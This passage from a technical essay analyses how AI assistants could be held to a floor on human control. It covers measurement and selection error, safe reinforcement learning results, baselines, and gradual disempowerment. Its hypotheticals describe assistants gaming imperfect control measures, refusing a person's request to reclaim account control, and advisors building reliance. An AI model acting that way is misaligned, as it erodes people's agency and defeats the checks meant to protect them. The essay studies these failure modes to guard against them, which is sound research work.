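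Rewarding the AI for goal-attainment power would remove that particular incentive, because the board scores minus infinity on that measure. But the AI would gain from any list of goals that made its score look high, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include one of the measure's inventors, do not claim that goal-attainment power is a safe objective by itself. They also compared measures in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches to exploit. The rankings of the 50 situations in each environment by channel capacity and by goal-attainment power still agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. An AI rewarded for one measure will often choose a situation that ranks lower on the other.

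Rewarding an assistant for one person's control can also reduce other people's control. Yang and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms so that a manager's calendar stays flexible, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. They prove that a bystander loses control overall when an assistant does this often enough for the losses to outweigh any incidental gains. An assistant that only has to meet a floor for the manager's control has no reason to reserve more rooms than the floor or the task requires. If it is rewarded for the manager's control, each further room increases its reward, and only a separate floor for each colleague would limit how many it takes.

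## How measurement error puts people below the floor

All of these designs rely on an estimate of how much control a person has, and errors in that estimate can put the person below the floor. How often this happens, and how far below the floor the person ends up, depend on the size of the errors and on whether the AI tends to choose plans for which the estimate is too high.

### One plan and one error

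Suppose the assistant chooses a plan that it estimates will leave the person with exactly 3 bits of control, the floor. The person's true control is equally likely to be above or below 3 bits if the error is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the true level, and if nothing known before the measurement suggests that the plan leaves more or less than 3 bits.

People fall below the floor half the time, but most of these violations are small. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, a person who falls below the floor is short by 0.4 bits on average and has about six open courses of action instead of eight. About 2 percent of the time, the shortfall exceeds one bit, leaving fewer than four courses. With a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, the average shortfall would be 0.04 bits.

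A single plan that leaves people exactly at the floor is dangerous if serious harm begins just below it, but merely leaves no slack if the floor is well above the level at which people suffer.

### Choosing among many plans

An AI that searches for the highest task reward compares many plans, and some will look acceptable only because of a measurement error. Selection error is the bias that arises when the AI chooses a plan partly because the measurement erred in that plan's favour.

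Consider plans that truly leave the person 2.5 bits, or between five and six courses. They break the floor, but they earn about 89 points, compared with 84 for an honest plan at 3 bits, so the assistant will use one if it passes the test. If errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, a plan passes when its error is at least one standard deviation in its favour, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 such plans passes is

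1 − 0.84^20, or about 97 percent.

With a margin of 1 bit, a plan needs an estimate of at least 4 bits to pass, so its error must be at least three standard deviations. The chance that at least one plan passes is 2.7 percent with 20 plans and 74 percent with 1,000.

| Plans compared | Chance that one passes, no margin | Chance that one passes, 1-bit margin | Margin that keeps the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
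| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.3 bits |
| 20 | 97% | 2.7% | 0.9 bits |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 74% | 1.4 bits |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2.2 bits |

The necessary margin grows slowly because large normal errors are so rare. The chance that an error exceeds z standard deviations in one direction is at most ½e^(−z²/2), so the chance that any of n plans has such an error is at most n times that. To keep it below δ, it is enough to set

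z = √(2 ln(n / 2δ)).

If each error has a standard deviation of σ bits, plans just below the floor require a margin of σz, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. Plans half a bit below the floor, like those in the table, need half a bit less. For 1,000 plans and a 5 percent chance, the formula gives about 1.65 bits, slightly more than the exact figure of 1.4.

Even a margin that grows slowly can become too large. The person starts with 5 bits of control, so a margin of 2.2 bits above a floor of 3 would require 5.2 bits, more than the person had to begin with. Even the plan that keeps all 32 courses open would fail the test more often than it passed. In this case, better measurement would help more than a larger margin. If the standard deviation of the measurement error were 0.25 bits, a margin of about 0.8 bits would be enough for a million plans.

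A second, independent measurement of the chosen plan also helps if the assistant gets only one attempt. A plan that leaves 2.5 bits passes the second check 16 percent of the time, no matter how many plans the assistant compared before the first check. But if the assistant can submit another plan after each failure, it can keep trying until one passes. Each such plan has a 2.5 percent chance of passing both checks, so at least one of 20 will pass both 40 percent of the time.

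### Errors that plans have in common

Errors are seldom fully independent. An assistant that misjudges how long employers keep job offers open will make the same mistake about every plan that relies on a job offer. Suppose the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.5. With 20 plans and no margin, the chance that at least one passes drops from 97 percent to about 65 percent. With 1,000 plans and a 1-bit margin, it drops from 74 percent to about 17 percent. If the errors are identical, the chance is the same as for a single plan, however many plans the assistant compares.

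When many plans share an error that overstates how much control they leave people, a whole group of plans below the floor passes the check, and the assistant picks the one with the highest task reward. Measuring again by the same method won't reveal the mistake.

The calculation also assumes that errors are unrelated to the task reward. Suppose the measure doesn't account for bookings lapsing when nobody sends a reminder. Skipping reminders saves the assistant time, so the plans with the highest rewards are also those where the measure most overstates people's control. No margin based on random errors covers this case, because the assistant finds such plans by seeking reward rather than by chance.

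### The optimizer's curse

Selection error is closely related to a known result in decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019) gives the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* by comparing the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the best option's, and a true value no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, so the chosen option's estimate cannot be below its true value on average.

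For equally good options with independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen on merit. With three options one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figure of 0.22. It falls to 0.07 only when the options are three standard deviations apart.

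Smith and Winkler's decision-maker maximizes the quantity that contains the errors, whereas the assistant maximizes task reward and uses the estimate of control only as a test. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a closer case, the systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. Marks considers this the most general of these curses. In the example, plans that truly leave 2.5 bits and pass the 3-bit test have an average estimate of about 3.26. Fewer such plans pass the 4-bit test, but those that do average about 4.14, which overstates control by more than twice as much. Someone who looks only at the estimate of an accepted plan cannot tell that the plan leaves a person below the floor.

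Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose the floor is 3 bits and the plans an assistant proposes leave people 2.5 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the same as that of the measurement error. The correction then gives equal weight to the estimate and the prior average, so an estimate of 3 bits implies an expected level of 2.75 bits and a 76 percent probability that the person is below the floor. The estimate must reach 3.5 bits before the expected level is 3 bits, and about 4.7 bits before the person has a 95 percent chance of being at or above the floor.

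If the prior information is right, this correction doesn't have to grow with the number of plans, because it already allows for how common bad plans are. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the required probabilities would come from. These probabilities would also have to describe the plans the assistant is likely to choose, and plans with a high task reward tend to leave people less control than the average plan does.

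Ben-Haim's alternative needs no probabilities. It ranks options by how much error they can absorb before they miss a requirement, which for a single plan is

(estimate − requirement) / error scale.

If the error scale is a standard deviation, requiring a score of at least k is equivalent to applying the margin in Wu and colleagues' ensemble method. This requirement protects against selection only if k is large enough for the number of plans compared.

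### Why learned costs come out too low

Research on safe reinforcement learning offers evidence that selection error occurs in practice, although the limits there are on cost rather than lost control. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that this error is a main reason why systems exceed their cost limits during training.

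A learning system usually estimates the cost of an action as the immediate cost plus the estimated cost of what follows. When a method such as Q-learning has exceeded its limit, it tries to reduce cost, so it assumes that the cheapest next action will follow. Suppose there are two possible next actions, both with a true cost of 10, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two is 8 three times in four, so it averages 9. In general, if ε is an error that averages zero and Q is the true cost of each action,

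E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q.

The bias can build up because each estimate feeds into the estimates for earlier situations. Suppose taking the minimum lowers the result by 0.1 at every step, and each future step counts 99 percent as much as the one before. The total bias b then satisfies b = 0.99(b + 0.1), so b is 9.9 units. That would be a serious error with a cost limit of 25.

Many newer methods train one neural network to estimate cost and another to choose actions, without taking an explicit minimum. When cost is too high, they adjust the second network towards actions with lower estimates, which also favours actions whose cost the first network has underestimated. Gao and colleagues tested two standard methods of this kind: constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how far the policy can change in each update, and PID Lagrangian, which uses a feedback controller to adjust a weight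 on cost. They measured a policy's true cost by averaging over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training in several environments.

Their remedy, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the system has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, measured by the distance to the ten nearest stored states. The weight on this extra cost rises when the system's estimates are below the costs it actually incurs and falls when they are above. The weight also shrinks over time, so that the estimates can converge on the true cost.

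Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, and they trained each method six times for 10 million steps. MICE brought the error in estimated cost close to zero. On the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training, and on the navigation tasks it broke the limit much less than the comparison methods, while earning similar or higher rewards.

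Two of their comparisons bear on margins. When they replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the system earned less, and it broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3, so adding a larger constant to the estimated cost was not reliably safer. They also trained two cost networks and used the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, because the two networks' errors remained correlated.

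The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It bounds how far a single update can exceed the limit, and the bound includes a term of

√(2φ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²,

where φ is the permitted size of the update, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average effect, in any state, that one step of the new behaviour has on expected cost. With the experimental settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this term is about 1,400 times ε. The case for MICE rests on the experiments.

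### Options that nobody uses

Gao and colleagues could measure the bias because the simulator gave the exact cost of every step, and 1,000 episodes were enough to find the average. No number of episodes would reveal a person's control, because control depends on what the person could have done. An observer sees only the action the person took and what followed, not what would have followed from the other actions.

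Trying an option is the most direct way to find out whether it is open, but some options can be used only once. Someone who accepts a job to check that the offer still stands may have to give up other offers. Testers could check a sample of the options that are harmless to try, but they may miss closed ones. If the assistant reports eight open options and two of them are closed, a test of three chosen at random misses both closed options 36 percent of the time.

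Any estimate of control therefore relies on a model of what would happen if people acted differently. Estimating goal-attainment power also requires a model of the person, and if that model overestimates the person's ability, the power estimate will be too high. Suppose someone has eight goals and would attain each with probability 0.8, but the model puts every probability at 1. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2, the estimate is 3 bits, while the true value is log2(8 × 0.8²), or about 2.4 bits.

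Even errors that cancel out on average can raise this estimate. Suppose a person has 32 goals and would attain each with probability 0.5, which gives log2(32 × 0.25) = 3 bits. If the model's probabilities are equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, they are right on average, but their squares average 0.29 instead of 0.25, so the estimate is about 3.2 bits. An assistant that relied on this estimate would take the person below the floor even if it did not select among plans.

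### Which way measures of control err

An estimate that can only be too low is safe to use with a floor. If the estimate is at least 3 bits, so is the person's control. Channel capacity is the most information a person's actions could send under any pattern of behaviour, so it has many such lower bounds. One is the information that the person's actual behaviour sends. A floor on that quantity would be cautious, even overcautious for people with settled habits.

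Estimating even that quantity is hard when the data consist of text. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, point out that a simple count treats two descriptions of the same situation as two different situations. This can make control appear where there is none. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two buttons that do nothing, and a program describes each result in new words. Each description appears only once in the data, so it is paired with only one button. A simple count would find that the buttons give 1 bit of control, when the true figure is zero.

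Song and colleagues instead train neural networks to recognize which later observations go with which earlier ones. One set of scores uses only the present observation, and another uses the observation together with the agent's action. Each set gives a lower bound on a quantity of information. They estimate control by subtracting the first bound from the second, and the result is not a bound in either direction. It is too high if the first bound is too low by more than the second is. The error is certain to disappear only with perfect training and unlimited examples for comparison.

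They checked the estimates on small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. This is good evidence that the method can rank situations by how much influence they give an agent, but little evidence that the estimated amounts are right. An estimator that added 1 bit to every true value would have a perfect rank correlation, but an assistant that used it to enforce a 3-bit floor would leave people with 2 bits.

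*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that its estimate of control may be off by a constant. This is harmless when an assistant only maximizes control, because adding the same amount to every plan's score leaves the same plan on top. With a floor, the error does change which plans pass. A floor therefore needs a more accurate measure than maximizing does, which weakens one of the arguments for preferring a floor.

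Other estimates of control are too high by design. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses the unpredictability of a programmer's next piece of text as an approximate upper bound on the programmer's control at that point. This works for finding predictable text, because control must be low wherever the upper bound is low. But it would fail badly as a test for a floor, because a person can be unpredictable without having any control. Someone who presses one of eight disconnected buttons at random would score 3 bits, the maximum for eight buttons, even though the buttons do nothing.

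### What goal revelation adds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how several of these quantities are related, using one they call goal revelation. This is the amount of information that an observer who watches events unfold would gain about which goal a person was pursuing. If there are N possible goals and all are equally likely, it is at most log2(N) bits. They show that

bound from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information sent by actual behaviour ≤ channel capacity.

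The first quantity comes from an argument about guessing. Suppose a person has eight goals, no two of which can be met together, and attains whichever one they pursue 90 percent of the time. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got is right at least 90 percent of the time. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, then limits the observer's remaining uncertainty to 0.75 bits. Goal revelation and channel capacity are therefore both at least 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 bits.

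None of these inequalities holds in reverse. The board of useless switches has a capacity of 9 bits, but the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their goal, because nothing they do brings any goal closer. In a second example, a person asks a device for one of two goals and gets it 90 percent of the time. Somebody then rewires the device so that each request produces the other's result. An observer who knows about the wiring still learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person now never gets what they want. A floor of 0.9 bits on goal revelation would permit both versions of the device.

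In these examples, the estimates of capacity and revelation are exact but still overstate what the person can achieve, so neither a margin nor more data would help. A designer who cares about people's goals has to measure attainment and can then draw conclusions about the other quantities.

A lower bound is safe to use, but it can be far below the quantity it bounds. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' 50,000 randomly generated situations, channel capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the bound from attainment 0.274. An assistant that had to keep this bound at or above a floor would often have to keep options open even though the person's capacity or revelation was already above that floor.

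Attainment also brings back the problem of options that nobody uses. The bound depends on how likely a person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that records of past behaviour cannot provide those probabilities. They therefore derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that records can provide. It compares P, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, with K/N, how often they would attain a goal by chance, where K is the average number of goals that a run of events satisfies:

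P log2(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log2((1 − P) / (1 − K/N)).

With eight goals, a success rate of 90 percent and an average of one goal satisfied per run, this again gives a bound of 2.25 bits. The bound is also positive when people do worse than chance, so it needs careful interpretation. If people never attained the goal they pursued but some other goal was always satisfied, the bound would be about 0.19 bits.

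The calculation assumes that people pursue all the goals equally often, but they usually pursue the ones that matter most in an emergency less often than the rest. Suppose someone makes a thousand requests of an assistant, and one of them is to take back control of their accounts. If the assistant refuses only that request, its recorded success rate is 99.9 percent over all thousand requests, and 100 percent until the person asks for control back.

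Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend this bound for monitoring a deployed system and advise against training on it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. A floor creates a similar pressure. Near 3 bits, the assistant gains about 11 points of task reward for each bit by which it overestimates people's control, so training on task reward also rewards finding plans that leave people less control than the measure indicates.

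## Whether the floor holds on average, at every moment, or against a moving baseline

Even if the assistant measured control perfectly, how well a floor of 3 bits protected people would depend on whether it applied to a person's average control, their control in every month, or their control relative to some earlier level.

### What an average permits

Someone who has 5 bits of control half the time and 1 bit the other half has 3 bits on average. A 3-bit floor on the average permits this, although 1 bit leaves the person only two courses of action.

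The assistant would not alternate like this if conditions never changed, because keeping 32 courses open one month and 2 the next earns an average of 66 points a month, while keeping 8 open throughout earns 84. But suppose the upkeep of each course is half a point in quiet months and 8 points in busy ones. Keeping 8 open throughout now earns an average of only 66 points a month. Keeping 32 open in quiet months and 2 in busy ones earns 84, the most that any plan can earn under the average floor. The person then has the least control in the busy months, when they may need it most.

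An average can also cover possible outcomes or starting points. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (*Sauté RL*, 2022) tested two standard methods that limit average cost on a simulated double pendulum. Both learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so they met the limit on average while the cost of individual runs varied widely. An assistant could likewise meet a floor on average while leaving some people with 5 bits and others with 1.

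Heitzig and Potham's measure of long-term power also combines good and bad periods, but gives the bad ones extra weight. For one person, with the aversion to inequality set to 1 both between people and over time, it averages 2^(−I), where I is the person's power in bits. Alternating between 5 bits and 1 then scores the same as a steady 1.9 bits, which is below a floor set at a steady 3 bits. A brief collapse could still meet that floor. Over ten equally weighted months, judged from the start, nine months at 5 bits would make up for a tenth month at 0.05 bits. If the aversion to inequality over time were 2 instead of 1, the tenth month would need at least 1.4 bits.

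### A budget for every run

Sauté RL is a method for keeping total cost within a budget on every run. The system keeps track of how much of the budget remains and treats that amount as part of the state of the world. If d is the budget, z the amount remaining and γ the discount factor for costs, then

z starts at d, and after each step becomes (z − cost of the step) / γ.

With γ = 1, this is ordinary subtraction. The system receives its normal task score while z is at least zero and a large penalty at every step once z is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, if an optimal policy for this altered problem has a finite expected total score, penalties included, it also earns the highest task score among policies that stay within the budget with probability one. In practice they use a finite penalty, which only approximates that guarantee.

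A policy that observes its remaining budget can take more risk when more is left. When the researchers hid this information on the double pendulum task, the policy left part of the budget unused and performed much worse.

The trained policies were run 100 times for each of five random seeds. On a simpler pendulum task, three learning algorithms with Sauté RL stayed within the budget on every run, while methods that limited average cost sometimes exceeded it. On a harder navigation task, a few Sauté runs exceeded the budget too. Most Sauté runs earned as much reward as runs under an average limit, but a few gave up the task to stay safe, which lowered the average reward. Sauté RL also enlarges the state the system has to learn about, and it does not prevent violations during training.

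To apply such a budget to human control, designers can add up the bits by which a person falls short of 5 each month. An average of 3 bits over ten months then means a budget of 20. If the budget must hold on every run, the assistant can't offset one person's bad luck with another's good luck, but it can still leave someone with five months at 5 bits and five at 1. Designers can rule out that pattern by counting only the bits below 3 and setting the budget to zero, which creates a floor of 3 bits in every month. In the example with quiet and busy months, this lowers the average reward by 18 points a month. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven forms of limit and also find that limits that must hold with certainty usually give more safety but less reward.

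A strict budget also stops protecting people once it runs out. In Sauté RL, the penalty is then the same whatever the system does next, so designers would need another rule to protect a person who has already fallen too far.

### From a total budget to a limit on each step

Wachi and colleagues prove that a total budget is equivalent to limiting each step to whatever remains of the budget. This limit is very loose at first. If the assistant may take 20 bits from the person over ten months, it could hold the person at 1 bit for the first five months.

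Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the budget more evenly. The limit on each step is

remaining budget / remaining steps,

which the method reduces further when conditions look dangerous, such as in dense traffic. A filter checks every action that the learned policy proposes and replaces any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. If the estimates are right and an acceptable replacement always exists, every action stays within its limit.

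For the person with ten months and 20 bits, the limit in the first month is 2 bits, which leaves a floor of 3 bits. But unused budget carries over. If the assistant takes nothing for five months, the limit rises to 20/5 = 4 bits, and the assistant can hold the person at 1 bit for the other five months. Apart from the adjustment for dangerous conditions, the limit never falls as long as every action respects it. Capping the limit at 2 bits would restore a floor of 3 bits in every month.

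Tomashevskiy tested the same learned policy with and without the filter on four simulated driving tasks with four levels of changing traffic. The filter reduced the mean collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Tomashevskiy did not test a filter with a fixed limit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from tracking the budget.

The reward lost depends on how often the filter intervenes. If it replaces at most 5 percent of actions, each replacement loses at most 10 points, and each step counts 99 percent as much as the one before, the total loss is at most 0.05 × 10 / 0.01 = 50 points.

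### When the floor is about to become unreachable

If the floor must hold every month, the assistant has to look ahead. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is too close and moving too fast to avoid it. The paper therefore distinguishes safe states, which meet the limit now, from feasible states, where some policy can keep meeting it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) applies the same test to a given policy, because that policy may lead to a violation even from a state that a better policy could keep safe.

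Suppose a person has eight open courses of action, two of which are job offers that expire next month, and the assistant can't open new ones. The person has 3 bits now but will have only log2(6), or about 2.6 bits, next month. To meet a 3-bit floor in both months, the person would need ten courses open now, including the two offers. A floor that applies to every future month can therefore make an AI leave people more than the minimum now, if it foresees the loss.

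*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives a rule for cases in which no policy can keep the limit, such as when an illness is reducing the person's control. The system maximizes reward wherever it can keep the limit at every step, and elsewhere it minimizes the size of future violations. Under this rule, the assistant would still try to reduce the shortfall when it could not keep the person above the floor, so even a person already below it would have some protection. But the assistant would also give up any amount of task reward to make an unavoidable shortfall slightly smaller.

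### Fixed and moving baselines

Designers can also define the floor relative to a baseline instead of choosing a number. Besides the floor at the starting level, Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that long-term human power must never decrease, but this rule may also be impossible to meet.

A baseline fixed at the start also gives an AI a reason to interfere with people's choices. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal, but it receives a penalty for differences from the starting state. Since eating the sushi is irreversible, the agent takes the dish off the belt. Similarly, someone who accepts a job gives up the other offers, and an assistant that had to keep the person at the starting 5 bits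 would have to discourage the choice or find new options to replace the lost ones. With a fixed floor of 3 bits, it could usually let the person decide.

If the baseline is the level in the previous period, the assistant does not have to restore what the person has already lost. Someone who drops from 5 bits to 4 because an employer withdraws some offers has a floor of 4 from then on. A rule against any decrease also discourages temporary help. If the assistant opens an extra course for a month, it cannot let the course lapse afterwards unless another replaces it.

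A third baseline is the control the person would have if the AI had done nothing. This removes the reason to interfere with the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. It also makes the illness case feasible, because the baseline falls with the person's control. But Krakovna and colleagues found that it can lead an agent to undo its own work. In one simulation, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023) calls this the offsetting problem. A floor counts only losses, so it would not reward an assistant for undoing its help, but it would permit the assistant to do so, and the task might give it a reason to.

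Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that an AI driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it stopped acting. Similarly, suppose an assistant handles all of a person's bookings and deadlines. If most of the 32 courses would lapse without it, the no-action baseline is close to zero and guarantees the person almost nothing.

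Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment avoids the incentive to undo earlier work, but it can miss delayed losses. Suppose the assistant deletes a reminder and a job offer expires three months later. By then, the offer would expire even if the assistant did nothing, so the comparison finds no new loss. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating what would follow from each action and from doing nothing, then comparing the two futures. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) objects that this method still removes all incentives for offsetting, including desirable ones. For example, an assistant that locks an account during a transfer should unlock it afterwards. Lindner and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that encourages useful offsetting and prevents harmful offsetting.

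### Small losses that add up

A rule that lets control fall by up to 1 percent from each period to the next allows it to fall to 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of its original level after 100 periods. Under this rule, someone who started with 5 bits of control could drop below 3 in the 51st period and have 1.8 left after the 100th.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyses a similar decline in people who rely on an AI for advice. In the model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message designed to build reliance raises ε by η(1 − ε). If ε starts at zero, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, the person still decides for themselves 37 percent of the time after 100 such messages.

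The advisor may have a reason to send these messages even if it is rewarded only for approval. In Oberman's example, each message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points, but greater reliance raises approval in every later round. If each round counts 99 percent as much as the one before, the best policy is to keep building reliance until the person makes only about 10 percent of their own decisions. A rule that lets each message change behaviour by at most the current ε never detects a problem, because every message automatically satisfies it and the limit rises with ε.

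A fixed cap on ε works better because the advisor can't move it. Oberman proves that such a cap limits how much the advisor can reduce what the person can secure from their present situation, but it does not reverse changes the advice has already made to that situation. Frequently resetting ε can remove the incentive to build reliance. When each round is weighted at 95 percent of the one before, the best advisor never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. Oberman calls the model behind these thresholds a deliberate caricature, and they illustrate the mechanism rather than predict how real advisors will behave.

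Oberman measures loss against what the person could have attained alone at the start. He notes that people's unaided skills fade with disuse, but his accounting leaves this out. If designers recalculated a no-action baseline every year, fading skills would lower the floor, and the AI could take more control.

Losses can also accumulate across many systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seeking power, as machines replace them in work, decision-making and even companionship. Comparing each system with its own no-action baseline would miss this loss if the other systems would have caused it anyway. Comparing people's control with a fixed floor would reveal the loss, but perhaps no single system could reverse it.

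### Shocks to a person held at the floor

A margin is useful even when measurement is perfect, because events outside the assistant's control also change people's options. Suppose the floor is 3 bits and the assistant holds a person exactly there, while independent, normally distributed monthly shocks raise or lower the person's control with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The person is then below the floor in half of all months. A margin of half a bit reduces this to 0.6 percent of months, because only a downward shock of more than 2.5 standard deviations would put the person below the floor.

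Even a 0.6 percent chance of a bad month adds up to a 53 percent chance of at least one in ten years. The table shows the level the assistant has to aim for under different forms of the same 3-bit floor, and how much task reward it loses by doing so in the original example, where each course needs 2 points of upkeep.

| What the floor requires | Level to aim for (bits) | Task reward lost |
|---|---|---|
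| At least 3 bits on average | 3 | 0 |
| At least 3 bits in 99.4% of months | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| A 95% chance of at least 3 bits in every month for ten years | 3.67 | 9.4 |
| Certainty of at least 3 bits in every month | No level is enough | – |

No target level can guarantee that the floor holds, because normally distributed shocks have no maximum size. If shocks could never exceed half a bit, aiming for 3.5 bits would be enough.

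The calculation also assumes that each shock lasts only a month. If shocks accumulate, as when employers withdraw offers for good, their combined standard deviation reaches 1 bit after 25 months. Someone who started with half a bit of margin would then have a 31 percent chance of being below the floor, unless the assistant had opened new options. It may have no options left to reopen if it has permanently closed 24 courses to save upkeep.

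Designers could limit the probability of a violation directly and let the assistant work out how much slack it needs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend a training method to such limits and use it to train controllers for a real humanoid robot and a drone. They point out that limiting the probability of a violation is not equivalent to limiting expected total cost. An average of three bad months per person could mean three for everybody, or 60 for one person in 20 and none for the rest.

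Estimating a small probability takes a lot of data. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound that requires at least 226,000 trial runs per update to keep the sampling error within one percentage point over 1,000 training updates, with a 5 percent chance of failure. A simulator might supply that many runs, but nobody could collect them by repeatedly exposing people to the loss of their options.

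## Where trained agents settle, and whether this carries over to human control

The boundary theorem describes the best permitted policy, but training usually produces a worse one. Safe reinforcement learning researchers routinely publish a system's final cost next to its limit, so there is plenty of evidence about where trained policies end up. In one broad comparison, only about one result in eight finished close to the limit.

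### Final costs on 26 tasks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) is a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Robots incur cost by entering hazardous areas or touching obstacles in the navigation tasks, and by moving too fast in the velocity tasks. The paper reports the final cost of eight methods on 26 tasks as a multiple of the cost limit.

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sort these eight methods into two families in *OmniSafe*, a software library for the field. Primal-dual methods learn a weight on cost. Convex optimization methods calculate each update from a simplified version of the problem that includes the limit. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method finished in a given range.

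| Method | Family | Under 50% of the limit | 50–90% | Within 10% of the limit | More than 10% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Primal-dual | 11 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| TRPO-Lag | Primal-dual | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| RCPO | Primal-dual | 3 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| CPPO-PID | Primal-dual | 12 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| CPO | Convex optimization | 7 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| PCPO | Convex optimization | 9 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| CUP | Convex optimization | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
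| FOCOPS | Convex optimization | 6 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| All | | 56 | 47 | 25 | 80 |

The limits did restrict behaviour, since proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained without any limit, exceeded the limit on every task, reaching between 1.3 and 38 times its value. But only 25 of the 208 results from agents trained with a limit were within 10 percent of it. On the velocity tasks, 39 of 48 results were more than 10 percent below the limit. On the navigation tasks, which are more random, 77 of 160 were more than 10 percent above it.

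The policies nearest the limit did not always earn the most reward. In one velocity task, where a hopping robot must move forward without going too fast, three methods earned 73 percent of PPO's reward while using less than half of the allowed cost. PPO-Lag used 89 percent of the allowed cost but earned only 58 percent of PPO's reward. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes only where the best policy lies. A worse policy may incur cost without gaining any reward from it.

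Programming details also affect where an agent settles. On a task in which a car-like robot presses buttons, FOCOPS finished at 1.2 times the limit with the benchmark's version of the code and at 6 times the limit with the original.

### Oscillating across the limit

A primal-dual method, also called a Lagrangian method, maximizes reward minus λ times cost. After each update of the policy, it changes the weight λ to

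max{0, λ + K × (cost − cost limit)},

where K controls how fast the weight changes. With a limit of 25 and K = 0.01, a policy with a cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2 per update. The weight keeps rising for as long as the cost is above 25. By the time the cost has come down to 25, the weight is too high, so the cost continues to fall. The weight then comes down gradually, and the cost eventually rises past the limit again.

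In a simplified model, this can last indefinitely. Suppose that training is continuous and that each update lowers the cost by as many units as λ is too high, or raises it by as many units as λ is too low. If λ starts at the right value and the cost starts at 45, the cost swings between 45 and 5, with a cycle of about 63 updates. The cost averages 25, but the policy breaks the limit half the time.

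Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed oscillation or overshoot in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a 2019 robot benchmark. They added a term to the weight λ proportional to the current excess cost, so λ responds at once. In the simplified model, adding 0.1 to λ for each unit of excess cost shrinks the swings to less than 3 percent of their original size within one cycle. They also added a term that raises λ whenever cost is increasing, which can slow a policy down before it reaches the limit.

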